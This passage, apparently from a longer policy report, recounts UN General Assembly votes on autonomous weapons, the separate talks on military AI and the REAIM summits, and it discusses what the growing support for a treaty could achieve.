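The General Assembly already discusses autonomous weapons alongside the CCW. It decides by majority vote, but its resolutions on them don't bind states. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted a second, resolution 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. That resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025. In den Bosch prepared a briefing for them on the Geneva mandate, which the Government of the Netherlands published in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee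 approved another text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia voted against it, as did the United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions.

Other resolutions deal with military AI as a whole, including software for intelligence, planning and logistics. This second process includes the resolution that received 165 votes in committee in November 2024 and the three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. These talks have no mandate to produce a treaty, but unlike the CCW talks, they can cover decision-support systems like Maven, which fall outside the definition the experts agreed in September.

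The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover the same broad subject outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. UNIDIR launched its work with companies at the third, in A Coruña in February 2026. At that summit, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of voluntary principles, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries had endorsed the previous summit's document, so government support for even non-binding commitments had fallen.

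### Geiss's remark a month later

Geiss told journalists on 20 October that Guterres's calls for a treaty were increasingly gaining support, and the available figures supported this. The number of states ready to negotiate had grown from 46 to over 70 in less than a year, and the campaign's broader count reached 98 in November. In the published accounts of the briefing, Geiss made no prediction about the Geneva talks.

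The November result shows how little that growth could achieve under the CCW's rules. Most of the new supporters were governments that had not been blocking the talks. Russia did not change its position, and the United States had moved the other way in its General Assembly vote a year earlier. In Beijing that summer, Geiss had already considered a broader convention on military AI unrealistic. The growing majority would have more effect on the narrower treaty on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where a vote could open negotiations without Russia's consent.
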